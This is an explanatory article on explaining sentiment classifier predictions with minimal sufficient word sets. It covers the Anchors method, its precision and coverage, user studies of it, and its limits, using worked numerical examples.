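# Explaining sentiment predictions with minimal sets of words

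## What it means for a few words to suffice, and why they can

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels the opinion in a text, usually as positive or negative. Researchers have trained such models on movie reviews, product reviews and social media posts since the early 2000s. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of learned numbers or more. The label alone does not show which parts of the text affected it, and looking at the numbers does not help much.

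One way to explain the label a model gives a review is to find a small set of words in the review that keeps the label the same when the other words are removed or changed. Even in a long review, two or three words are sometimes enough. Researchers call these sets sufficient reasons, prime implicants, abductive explanations, anchors, or sufficient input subsets, partly because they define them differently. They also disagree about whether a set shows how the model reached its decision or only states a condition under which the output stays the same near one input. Settling that question first requires exact definitions, because two people who both write "these words suffice" may be making claims of very different strength.

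### A review, a classifier and its score

Suppose a classifier gives every word in its vocabulary a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and outputs "positive" when the total is above 0. We apply it to this review: "A superb cast and a moving final act make up for a thin plot and a dull first hour." The weights are +2.5 for "superb", +1.2 for "moving", −0.8 for "thin", −1.3 for "dull" and 0 for every other word. The total is 1.6, so the label is positive.

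Models of this kind treat a text as a bag of words, so their predictions depend on which words occur and how often, but not on word order. They are good test cases for an explanation method because they are simple enough that anyone can see what they compute and compare it with the method's explanation.

Many classifiers output a probability as well as a label, usually by applying the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any total t into a number between 0 and 1. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, note that σ(t) exceeds 1/2 exactly when t exceeds 0, so labeling a review "positive" when its probability is above 1/2 gives the same labels as using the sign of the total. The example review has a probability of about 0.83 of being positive. "Superb" alone has 0.92, which is higher than the whole review because both criticisms have been removed. "Moving"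 alone has 0.77.

The threshold does not have to be one half. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) write every decision as f(x) ≥ τ, where f(x) is the model's score for the text x and τ is a threshold that the user picks. If τ were 0.8 in the example, "superb" alone would still reach it, but "moving" alone would not. Whether a set of words suffices therefore depends on the exact decision it has to preserve.

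Carter and colleagues need only black-box access to the model, which means being able to feed in texts and read off scores. Outsiders often have no other kind of access, since firms tend to offer models through an interface that hides the internal numbers. In the example, the weights are visible and simple arithmetic shows which words suffice. With a neural network, one has to alter the text, run the model again and see how the score changes.

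A network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar words have nearby embeddings. Which words count as similar depends on the training. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, trained embeddings of 50 numbers per word on movie reviews and listed the nearest neighbours of a few words. When the training used only which words appear together, the neighbours of "ghastly" included "hideous" but also "predators" and "tube". When it also used the reviews' star ratings, the neighbours were "embarrassingly", "trite", "laughably", "atrocious" and "appalling". Because embeddings are numbers, averaging several or shifting one slightly gives a stand-in for a missing word. Carter and colleagues use the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary as their blank.

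### The reviews in the experiments

Most of the evidence about sufficient words comes from three collections of reviews. The best known is the IMDB dataset, which Maas and colleagues built from the Internet Movie Database. It has 50,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, with no more than 30 for any one movie. Reviews that gave at least 7 stars out of 10 count as positive, those that gave 4 or fewer count as negative, and those in between are left out. Stanford distributes the dataset as 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, and its *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes them as highly polar.

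No movie occurs in both halves, which keeps a model from doing well by memorising the names of characters. That was possible in an older collection of 2,000 reviews, where Maas and colleagues found that for about half the reviews in each test portion, the training portion contained a review of the same movie with the same label. A few words could also suffice for the predictions of a model that had memorised names, but they would be those names rather than words that express sentiment.

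The Stanford Sentiment Treebank labels the sentiment of phrases as well as whole sentences. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) split 11,855 sentences from movie reviews into their grammatical parts and had three people rate each of the resulting 215,154 phrases on a scale from very negative to very positive. The labels therefore show how people judge fragments like "a moving final act" on their own. This is similar to testing whether a set of words is sufficient, where a model has to classify those words without the rest of the text.

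The third collection, from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012), contains nearly 1.6 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate each beer on feel, look, smell and taste as well as overall. Different words should matter to each rating, and the same word can count for one and against another. "Warm", for example, may be praise for a beer's colour but a complaint about its taste. For 1,000 of the reviews, two people who knew beer marked which aspect each sentence discusses. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa score of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. An earlier attempt with crowd workers had matched the researchers' own labels only about 30 percent of the time. Later work can compare a model's sufficient words with the experts' labels.

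### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, smallest

A set of words in a review is sufficient if the label stays the same when the other words are replaced. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a study of small language models, gives the strict version of this definition, in which a set S is sufficient for the label of x if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same label. Many methods use a weaker condition that doesn't have to hold for every such input.

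For now, a blank with weight 0 replaces each omitted word. In the example, keeping only "superb" gives a total of 2.5 and keeping only "moving" gives 1.2, so either word suffices alone. "Thin" and "dull" do not suffice, alone or together. The complete review always suffices, since keeping every word changes nothing. Sufficiency alone is therefore not informative, so the definitions also require the sets to be small.

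A minimal set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any of its words are removed. A smallest set is a sufficient set with the fewest words. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set can be longer than the smallest. Suppose another classifier outputs "positive" when it finds either the word "superb" or the two words "well" and "acted", and a review contains all three. Then {superb} is minimal, and so is {well, acted}, because neither of its words is enough without the other, but only {superb} is smallest. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, call the two notions subset-minimal and cardinally-minimal. A minimal set is much easier to find in practice, while finding a smallest set is computationally intractable for neural networks in general.

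Removing one word at a time is a valid test of minimality if adding words to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. *MiSS* (2026), a paper on classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, states this assumption. With blanks, it can fail even in the four-word example: "moving" suffices, but "moving" together with "dull" gives −0.1, which does not. The test still works there because the weights simply add up. It can fail for a classifier that handles negation well. In "This show is never not funny," the set {never, not, funny} suffices for a positive label. Removing "never" leaves "not funny," removing "not" leaves "never funny," and removing "funny" leaves no opinion, so the set passes the test. But "funny" alone also suffices, so the set is not minimal.

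A word is necessary if removing it from the full review changes the label, whereas sufficiency is tested by keeping the word and removing the rest of the review. Deleting "superb" from the example leaves 1.2 − 0.8 − 1.3 = −0.9, and the label flips to negative. Deleting "moving" leaves 0.4, and the label stays positive. Under this rule, "superb" is therefore both sufficient and necessary, while "moving" is sufficient but not necessary. Reading {moving} as "the reason for the label" can mislead, because the review would have got the same label without that word.

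### Three rules for the missing words

Everything in the last few paragraphs depended on the blank that replaced the omitted words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing definitions of sufficiency into three kinds, according to what replaces those words. In the paper's notation, S is the set of kept positions and S̄ is the set of remaining positions. The expression (x_S; z_S̄) is a text with the original words of x at the kept positions and words from another text z elsewhere. The model f outputs one score per label, and "arg max" picks the label with the highest score.

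A *baseline* sufficient reason uses one fixed text z as the filler:

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

In words, the model gives the review with the fixed filler the same label as the full review. The blank in the example is a filler of this kind. For BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by guessing hidden words, the natural filler is the mask symbol that marked those words in training. The test takes only one run of the model, but a different filler may give a different answer.

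A *probabilistic* sufficient reason draws the filler at random from a distribution D:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[\arg\max_j f(z)_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \;\middle|\; z_S = x_S\right] \geq 1-\delta$$

An anchor is a set of words kept from a review such that, among random texts that share those words with the review, at least a fraction 1 − δ get the same label as the review. The user picks δ, the tolerated failure rate.

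A *robust* sufficient reason must survive the worst filler in an allowed region:

$$\forall z \in B_p^{\epsilon}(x):\quad \arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

The region B contains every z within a distance ε of the original x, and the subscript p denotes the distance measure. For text, the distance is usually between embeddings, so the filler can be a near-synonym or a slightly shifted embedding. If any filler in the region changes the label, the set is not sufficient. Some papers drop the distance limit and allow any value.

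The four-word example shows how much the rules can differ. Under the random rule, each omitted opinion word gets a weight of −1.5, 0 or +1.5 with equal probability, while neutral words stay neutral. If only "superb" is kept, the three omitted opinion words have 27 equally likely combinations of weights. The label fails when these weights add up to −3 or less, which happens in 4 combinations, so "superb" keeps the label in 23 of 27 cases (85 percent). If only "moving" is kept, the label fails when the weights add up to −1.5 or less, so "moving" keeps it in 17 of 27 cases (63 percent). Under the worst-case rule, each omitted opinion word gets a weight of −1.5.

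| Words kept | Total with blanks | Label kept with random words | Total in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 31 of 81 | −6.0 |
| moving | 1.2 | 17 of 27 | −3.3 |
| superb | 2.5 | 23 of 27 | −2.0 |
| moving, dull | −0.1 | 3 of 9 | −3.1 |
| superb, moving | 3.7 | 9 of 9 | 0.7 |

When blanks replace the other words, there are two minimal sets, {superb} and {moving}. When random words replace them, the answer depends on δ. A user who wants the label in 80 percent of cases gets {superb}, and one who wants it in 95 percent gets {superb, moving}. In the worst case, {superb, moving} is the only minimal set. With no words kept (the first row), random words produce a positive label in 38 percent of cases, so keeping "moving" raises the rate by only 25 points, to 63 percent.

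Because the weights add up, the worst case is easy to work out from how far the total would fall if each word turned into its worst replacement. Replacing "superb" would lower the total by 4.0, "moving" by 2.7, "thin" by 0.7 and "dull" by only 0.2, since "dull" is already nearly as bad as the worst replacement. The total can fall by 1.6 before the prediction changes. "Dull" and "thin" can therefore both be replaced, which lowers the total by at most 0.9, but "moving" can't be replaced as well. Bassan and colleagues use the same idea in their 2026 work on neural additive models, networks that compute a separate score for each input feature and sum the scores. They rank the features by how much each could lower the total and keep those at the top of the list.

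An ordinary neural network offers no such shortcut. A black-box user can run the blank test once and the random test a few hundred times, but cannot run the worst-case test. As *MiSS* points out, continuous inputs have infinitely many possible fillers, so no number of queries can cover them all. Text has finitely many, but still too many to try. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a review with 100 words left out has 10^400 possible fillers. The worst-case test therefore requires a proof about the model, and a proof requires access to the model's internals.

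A set of words that keeps the label under every allowed filler also keeps it with blanks, if the blank is an allowed filler, and is certain to keep it with random words drawn from the same region. The reverse implications do not hold, and neither blanks nor random words are always the harder test. Blanks were the easiest of the three tests in the four-word example, but they were much harder than random words for a BERT classifier that Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained on the IMDB reviews. They applied Anchors, a search method that tests candidate words by random replacement, and the sets it found averaged 1.12 percent of the review. These sets kept the label for 89.1 percent of the test reviews when random words filled the gaps, and for 39.6 percent when the mask symbol did. (On about a fifth of the reviews, the search exceeded its ten-minute limit.) A text that consists almost entirely of mask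 symbols is unlike anything in the classifier's training on reviews, and the classifier's output on such a text need not be neutral.

### Why a few words can be enough

The simplest reason a few words can suffice is that the classifier reduces a review, which may contain several hundred words, to one of two labels. In the example, the label depends only on the sign of the total. The review scores 1.6, but a score of 0.1 or 10 would have given the same label. A set of words therefore only has to give the total the right sign, and doesn't have to reproduce the score or the balance of praise and criticism.

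The position of the line also matters. In the example, a blank review scores 0 and is labelled "negative", so any word with a positive weight is enough to change the label to positive. A negative review needs no words to get its label, so its smallest sufficient set is empty, which is correct but useless as an explanation. Carter and colleagues' method returns no set in this situation, when the blank text already reaches the threshold. For beer reviews scored from 0 to 1, they also use two thresholds, at least 0.85 for strong praise and at most 0.45 for strong criticism, so that a nearly neutral score counts as neither.

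A few words can also suffice because they express most of a text's sentiment. Socher and colleagues remark that bag-of-words classifiers can do well on longer documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome" or "exhilarating". Their phrase labels are consistent with this, since people judged most short phrases neutral. Word counts alone predict sentiment well. In Maas and colleagues' experiments on the IMDB reviews, where guessing gives 50 percent, bag-of-words classifiers were right about 88 percent of the time, and adding learned embeddings raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

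An experiment by Carter and colleagues also gives direct evidence of this. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network common before 2018 that processes a text word by word, to predict a beer's aroma rating from its review. They then looked for sufficient input subsets, minimal sets of words that keep the score above the threshold when all other words are masked with the average embedding. The median set made up 3.9 percent of the text, or about six words in a 150-word review, and the longest made up 17.3 percent. They also masked words one at a time in the full reviews. The median change in the score was 0.0112 for words inside the sets and 0.000015, about 750 times less, for all other words, so masking most single words had practically no effect on the prediction.

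Reviewers also tend to repeat their verdict. Someone who loved a film may say so at the start, again when discussing the acting, and once more at the end, and each of these passages may be enough by itself for the prediction. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three non-overlapping sets of words that were each sufficient for a positive aroma score. The reviewer had called the smell "phenomenal" and then described vanilla, bourbon, caramel and dark fruit. This repetition makes a word sufficient but unnecessary, because another passage still supports the prediction if that word is removed. For most of the reviews, however, the search found only one or two such sets.

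The choice of data also helps keep the sets small. The IMDB collection leaves out every review with 5 or 6 stars, so most of its reviews have a clear verdict and contain much more evidence for it than the classifier needs. Lukewarm reviews would contain less surplus evidence, so their sets would probably be longer.

None of this guarantees a short set. When Bassan and colleagues ran the search for sufficient input subsets on their BERT classifier in 2025, the sets averaged 22.57 percent of an IMDB review, several times the share in the beer experiment, although the explanations are nominally of the same kind. The cause of the gap is hard to identify because the two studies used different networks, reviews and masks, and one reports a mean and the other a median. The figure of "two or three words" therefore applies to certain models under certain rules, not to reviews in general.

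### Where adding weights fails

The four-word classifier could never learn the phrase "not bad". Suppose it should label "good" and "not bad" positive, and "bad" and "not good" negative. Adding "not" to "bad" must then raise the total, which requires "not" to have a positive weight, but adding it to "good" must lower the total, which requires a negative weight. Changing the threshold does not resolve this conflict. The model needs a way for one word to change the effect of another.

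Socher and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They took 21 positive sentences and their negations and counted how often a model switched from positive to negative. A classifier that counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words switched in 19 percent of cases. Their own network, which combines words step by step along the grammar of the sentence, switched in 71.4 percent. Sentences of the form "X but Y", where the second half usually decides the overall sentiment, were hard for both. On 131 of them, the word-pair classifier got all the relevant parts right in 27 percent of cases and the network in 41 percent. These results are from 2013 and modern language models do far better, but the reason for the failure has not changed. It is easier to see in single sentences than in long reviews, which contain enough plain praise or blame to outweigh a few misread phrases.

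When words interact, a sufficient set has to include whole combinations. Lopardo and colleagues show a restaurant review that praises the food and then adds that the service is "not bad" and the prices are fine. Anchors finds the set {great, not, bad, fine} for the review's positive label. Out of context the list is confusing, because "not" and "bad" look like evidence for a negative label until the reader puts the phrase back together.

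Negation also causes a problem for the definition itself. The three rules above replace words one for one, so the text keeps its length and the full review always suffices. Suppose instead that the label must also hold for any longer text containing the kept words. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, consider the complete text "great", which is positive, and the text "not great", which contains it and is negative. Under this definition, even the whole text "great" is not a sufficient explanation of its label. They prove that a method that always returns sufficient parts exists if and only if no text is contained in a text with a different label. They found such pairs in nine of the ten datasets they checked, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment. If words can only be deleted from the original text, a sufficient set always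 exists, but they show that for some tasks it then carries no information about the classifier.

How many sets there are, and how long, also depends on the form of the decision rule. Carter and colleagues work this out for simple cases. For a weighted sum, their search picks the words that contribute most, in order, until the total reaches the threshold. Next, let the model look for several separate patterns and take the highest of their scores:

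$$f(x) = \max\{g_1(x_{S_1}), \dots, g_L(x_{S_L})\}$$

Each g is the score of one pattern, and S₁ to S_L are the groups of words in which the patterns occur. Taking the maximum makes this an "any of these" rule. If every pattern in the review reaches the threshold and needs all its words to do so, the search returns L short sets, one for each pattern. If the model takes the minimum instead, the rule becomes "all of these". The lowest score then has to reach the threshold, so every pattern must be present, and the search returns one long set containing all the words. A beer review that mentions vanilla, plum and caramel could yield three one-word sets or one three-word set, depending on which rule the model uses.

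The number of words needed also depends on the label. Weinbauer and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "A or B". If A is true and B is false, "A is true" is enough to explain the positive outcome. A negative outcome requires both A and B to be false, so a strict explanation must mention both. A classifier that assigns a positive label when any one of several conditions holds can therefore have one-word explanations for its positive labels and long ones for its negative labels, regardless of how thoroughly it processes either kind of text.

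Random replacement complicates "all of these" rules when a review repeats a required word. Lopardo and colleagues study a classifier that outputs "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the method returns {very, good}, which matches the rule exactly. In their version of the random test, a coin toss decides whether each left-out word is removed, and the label must stay the same in at least 95 percent of cases. If only "good" is kept and "very" occurs four times in the review, all four copies are removed in 1 case out of 16. The label then stays the same in 94 percent of cases, so {good} narrowly fails. With five copies, all are removed in only 1 case out of 32, the label stays the same in 97 percent, and {good} passes. In runs of the standard software, "very" did mostly drop out of the explanation at the fifth copy, although the classifier still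 requires it.

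## The view that a high-probability word rule explains the prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced anchors with a practical standard of explanation in mind, which is that people understand a model when they can predict what it will do with new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people don't have to predict every case, but that someone who often feels sure and is often wrong has not understood the model. They call the share of confident predictions that are correct "human precision".

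They developed the method as an alternative to explanations that give each word a weight. The best known of these is LIME, which the same three researchers had published two years earlier. LIME makes about a thousand copies of a text with random words deleted, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. It then shows the reader a few words with their weights.

The main example is the sentence "This movie is not bad", which an LSTM labels positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight, which is accurate for this sentence, since deleting "not" leaves "This movie is bad". A reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to make a positive label more likely there too. The list of weights doesn't show where it stops being valid. The anchor for the first sentence is {not, bad}, which means a reader can expect a positive label when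 a sentence contains both words. The anchor for a sentence with "not good" is {not, good}, with a negative label. If a sentence contains "not" but not "bad", the reader can see that the first rule doesn't apply and makes no prediction from it. Rules also don't require the reader to add up weights.

### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe a rule. Let x be the original text, f the model and A a set of words from x. Let D be the distribution of altered copies of x, and D(z | A) the same distribution restricted to copies z that contain the words in A. The precision of A is the share of those copies that keep the original label:

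$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The coverage of A is the share of all altered copies that contain its words, where A(z) is 1 if z contains them and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[A(z)\right]$$

Since precision alone would favour long rules, the method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough:

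$$\max_{A} \ \mathrm{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left[\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq 1-\delta\right] \geq 1-\alpha$$

Here 1 − δ is the required precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The second probability is needed because the method estimates precision from a sample, and α, which they set to 0.05, is the accepted risk that the estimate is misleading.

The 2018 method makes altered copies of a sentence by replacing words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, preferring words whose embeddings are close to the original word's. The copies have the same length as the original and mostly read as English. The software that the researchers released instead uses, by default, the coin tosses described in the previous section. Lopardo and colleagues point out that it also replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNK". A rule with k words then applies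 to about one in 2^k copies, so the rule with the highest coverage is the shortest one.

### How the search works

A review of 100 words has 2^100 possible rules, far too many to test. The simplest version of the search starts with an empty rule. In each round it tries adding each remaining word to the current rule, estimates the precision of each resulting rule, and keeps the best. It stops when a rule reaches the required precision.

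The four-word review from the previous section illustrates this. Each omitted opinion word again gets a random weight of −1.5, 0 or +1.5, so there are few enough cases to count exactly.

| Word added | Round 1: precision alone | Round 2: precision with "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 23 of 27 (85%) | – |
| moving | 17 of 27 (63%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| a neutral word | 31 of 81 (38%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
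| thin | 10 of 27 (37%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| dull | 10 of 27 (37%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

No single word reaches 95 percent, so the search keeps "superb" and goes on. In the second round "moving" brings the precision to 100 percent, and the search returns {superb, moving}. The row for "thin" is odd. "Thin" is a criticism, yet keeping it raises the precision of "superb" from 85 to 89 percent, because it occupies a place where a random word might have been worse. A word can therefore make a rule more reliable without supporting the label. (With the coin tosses of the released software, "superb" would be enough alone, since deleting other words from this review can never outweigh it.)

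With a neural network, the search has to estimate each rule's precision by running the model on altered copies, ideally without wasting runs on poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler looking for the best-paying slot machine in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each altered copy is a play that pays out if the copy keeps the label. An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which candidates to test. For every candidate, it maintains a range that probably contains the true precision. It then draws new copies for only two candidates: the one with the highest average so far, and whichever of the others has the range that reaches highest. It stops when the top of the second candidate's range is at most 0.1 above the bottom of the first's. With 95 percent probability, the chosen rule's precision is then within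 0.1 of the best candidate's. In the second round of the example, the precisions of "moving" and "thin" differ by 11 points, so this guarantee is just strong enough to tell them apart.

A separate check compares the winning rule with the required 95 percent. If the rule's range includes values both above and below 95 percent, the method draws more copies until the range is entirely above or below it.

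Adding one word at a time to a single rule can miss useful pairs, because neither "not" nor "bad" may look promising alone and the search can discard both before testing them together. The full method therefore uses beam search, which carries the ten best rules from each round into the next. Once it finds a valid anchor, it drops every rule with lower coverage, because adding words can only lower coverage further. The search always ends, since in the worst case it returns the whole text. Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes for each explanation.

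### Tests with simulated and real users

The first test used simulated users and three tabular datasets, which covered whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a released prisoner is arrested again, and whether a loan goes bad. Each simulated user saw an explanation for one person and applied it to people in a separate test set. With anchors, 93.4 to 99.7 percent of the users' predictions were right, depending on the dataset and the model. Users who applied LIME's weights to everyone were right in 65.7 to 81.0 percent of cases.

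That comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage, because a sensible user would not apply its weights to everyone. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who predicted only when the sum of LIME's weights was decisive, with a cut-off tuned on the test set to match the precision of anchors. The two methods then differed only in how many people they covered, and neither was better overall, since anchors covered more people in the loan data and LIME covered more in the income data. A single anchor often covered very few people. For a neural network that predicted rearrest, the average was 1.1 percent of the test set.

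The second test had 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They first saw ten of a model's predictions, then one explanation, and then two. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases or answered "I don't know". Their perceived coverage is the share of cases for which they made a prediction. The table gives Ribeiro and colleagues' results for the two datasets about people.

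| Task, explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |

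Students worked faster with anchors than with LIME in all four conditions. Their precision was much higher with anchors in two conditions and no better in the other two. In a further task, they predicted how a model would answer questions about two images. Their precision was 93.0 and 98.9 percent with anchors, compared with 57.5 and 76.3 percent with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

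The coverage columns qualify this success. Multiplying precision by coverage gives a rough count of correct predictions per 100 cases. After one explanation of the income model, that count is about 61 with LIME and 43 with anchors, compared with 44 without any explanation. For rearrest, the counts are 54 with LIME, 24 with anchors and 53 without explanations. Much of the gain in precision thus came from students answering less often, which is how the method is meant to work. This is useful where a wrong guess does more harm than no guess, but it doesn't show that the students could predict the model in more cases than before.

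Neither test involved sentiment, but two years later Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one that did, using a neural network trained on short excerpts from movie reviews. They made three changes relevant to the result. Participants had to answer every item, because letting them skip items favours explanations that apply to few cases. The model was wrong on half the items, so participants couldn't do well by judging the review and ignoring the model. A first round measured how well participants did after seeing the same examples without explanations.

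In that first round, participants predicted the text model's output correctly 62.7 percent of the time. Anchors raised this by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −8 to +11. LIME raised it by 1.0 point, also with a wide interval. The study had only 32 undergraduates across all conditions, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit. Still, it is the more relevant test for movie reviews, and neither method clearly helped. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them, so the preference of the 21 students is weak evidence.

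### Which words the method selects

User studies measure what people do with a rule. Another approach is to apply the method to classifiers whose workings are known and check whether it returns the right words. Lopardo and colleagues did this mathematically for a simplified version of the released software that tests every possible rule instead of searching approximately.

For a weighted sum, the answer is reassuring. Many classifiers of this kind multiply the count of each word by a number v that is larger for words that are rare in the training reviews. If λ is the word's coefficient, each occurrence of the word adds λv to the total. Let m be the number of times word j occurs in the review and a the number of those occurrences that the rule keeps. A coin toss decides about each of the others, so on average half of them stay. In a long review the total then roughly follows a bell curve,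 and the precision of rule A is approximately

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}\right)$$

where λ₀ is a constant and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the fraction into a probability. The top of the fraction is the average total and the bottom is its spread. Keeping a word with a positive weight raises the average and narrows the spread, so both changes help. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, unless λ₀ is too negative, a search based on this approximation picks only words with positive weights and takes them in order of λv until the precision is high enough. The oddity with "thin" cannot occur in this setting, because deleting a criticism is always at least as good for a positive label as keeping it.

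The software follows this order less closely than the theory suggests. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the top words by λv, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. The average was 0.69 for short restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for IMDB reviews. It rose to 0.59 for IMDB reviews that the classifier labelled positive with a probability below 0.75. They explain that when a review is clearly positive, many small sets of words pass the 95 percent test, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. The words in such an anchor do suffice, but a second run might return others. In one experiment, four of the most frequent anchors contained "indie", a word that a complete search would never include because its coefficient was zero.

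They found a similar pattern in small neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. After the same adjustment for rarity, anchors tended to contain the words the output was most sensitive to, and the match was closer for uncertain predictions.

Classifiers with an "or" are more troubling because the explanation can omit part of their rule. Suppose a model outputs "positive" if a review contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good", and each word occurs once. The proof by Lopardo and colleagues gives the exact precisions. With no words kept, 62.5 percent of the copies stay positive. Keeping "not" or "bad" alone raises this to 75 percent. Keeping both gives 100 percent, and so does keeping "good" alone. Since {good} is shorter, it is always the anchor, and the explanation omits the condition that uses "not" and "bad".

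Lopardo and colleagues consider this satisfying, because the method is supposed to find the smallest sufficient rule and does. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, had viewed the same case less favourably. They expected the explanation to include all three words, because the decision depends on all three. LIME shows all three, giving "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a higher one. They also explained the same review for a simpler classifier that checks only for "good". The anchor was again {good}, so a reader could not use it to tell the two models apart, whereas LIME's weights differ between them.

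Both judgments are reasonable, because they answer different questions. {good} is a correct condition for the label to stay the same in both models, but it doesn't fully explain how the first model decides. A user who relied on it could not predict that "not bad" will also get a positive label. This doesn't mislead a careful reader, because the anchor applies only to reviews that contain "good". Dropping "very" in the previous section does mislead, because the anchor {good} then applies to every review with "good" and is false for those without "very".

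### How far a rule reaches

The case for anchors depends on readers being able to apply a rule to new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write that if the sentence contains "not" and "bad", the model will predict "positive" with probability at least 0.95. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation page of an open-source toolbox that includes the method, makes the stronger claim that {not, good} guarantees a negative label, whatever else the review contains.

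The measurements do not support either statement. The method estimates the precision of {not, bad} on altered copies of "This movie is not bad", all of which have about five words, with "not" directly before "bad". The review "The plot was not interesting and the acting was bad" also contains both words, so the rule as written applies to it, but a competent classifier will label it negative. No altered copy resembles this review, so reviews like it did not affect the 95 percent estimate. The problem is worse for longer reviews, many of which will contain "not" and "bad" in separate places.

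A high-probability word rule can also fail when the classifier ignores word order, as the four-word classifier does. {superb, moving} has a precision of 100 percent under the random rule, but a longer review with "superb", "moving" and three uses of "dull" scores 3.7 − 3.9 = −0.2 and is negative. None of the altered copies could include this case because they have room for only two other opinion words.

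This is also why the good results on tables are weak evidence about text. For tables, the method keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest from real rows, so its precision is an estimate for actual people, and the simulated test confirmed that estimate on people the method had not used. An early version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), also did well on two tables, but the paper notes that the models behaved simply over much of the data and that this suits anchors. The 2018 paper has no comparable test for sentiment, which would require collecting real reviews that contain an anchor's words and counting how many get the predicted label.

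Coverage is similarly ambiguous. Under the 2018 definition, a coverage of 0.25 means that the rule applies to a quarter of the altered copies, not to a quarter of all reviews. Lopardo and colleagues use the word for the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor, which is closer to what a reader would assume.

One of the limits Ribeiro and colleagues discuss is that two anchors with opposite labels can apply to the same text. For example, "The acting is not good and the plot is bad" contains the words of both {not, bad} and {not, good}. They expect such conflicts to be rare because each rule is very precise, and they suggest warning the user or raising the precision threshold when one occurs. That expectation is doubtful for text because it assumes that the rules remain precise beyond the altered copies.

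Anchors can also become too long to be useful when a prediction is close to the decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gives a man a probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his data flips the prediction, so the anchor has to list nine of his twelve attributes. It applies to hardly anyone else and shows only that the prediction was close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may be more informative in such cases. Conversely, according to Alibi's documentation, the method returns an empty anchor when almost no alteration changes the label, which is common when one label is much more frequent than the other.

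They also call the choice of altered copies an open problem. The 95 percent figure depends on that choice, and the remaining 5 percent may include ordinary sentences. Later researchers searched for worst-case replacements and found some that changed the label for most of the anchors they tested.

### Larger models and retrieved documents

Computing time has become a bigger obstacle as classifiers have grown. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per text when the original method explained sentiment predictions by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their version took 59 seconds and needed 87 percent fewer altered copies of the text. It stores unfinished rules from earlier texts, with a precision of about 80 percent. For a new text, it finds the most similar earlier text and replaces each word in that text's rule with the most similar word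 in the new one. For example, "best" in a rule from a film review might become "nice". The usual search then continues from the adapted rule until the precision reaches 95 percent.

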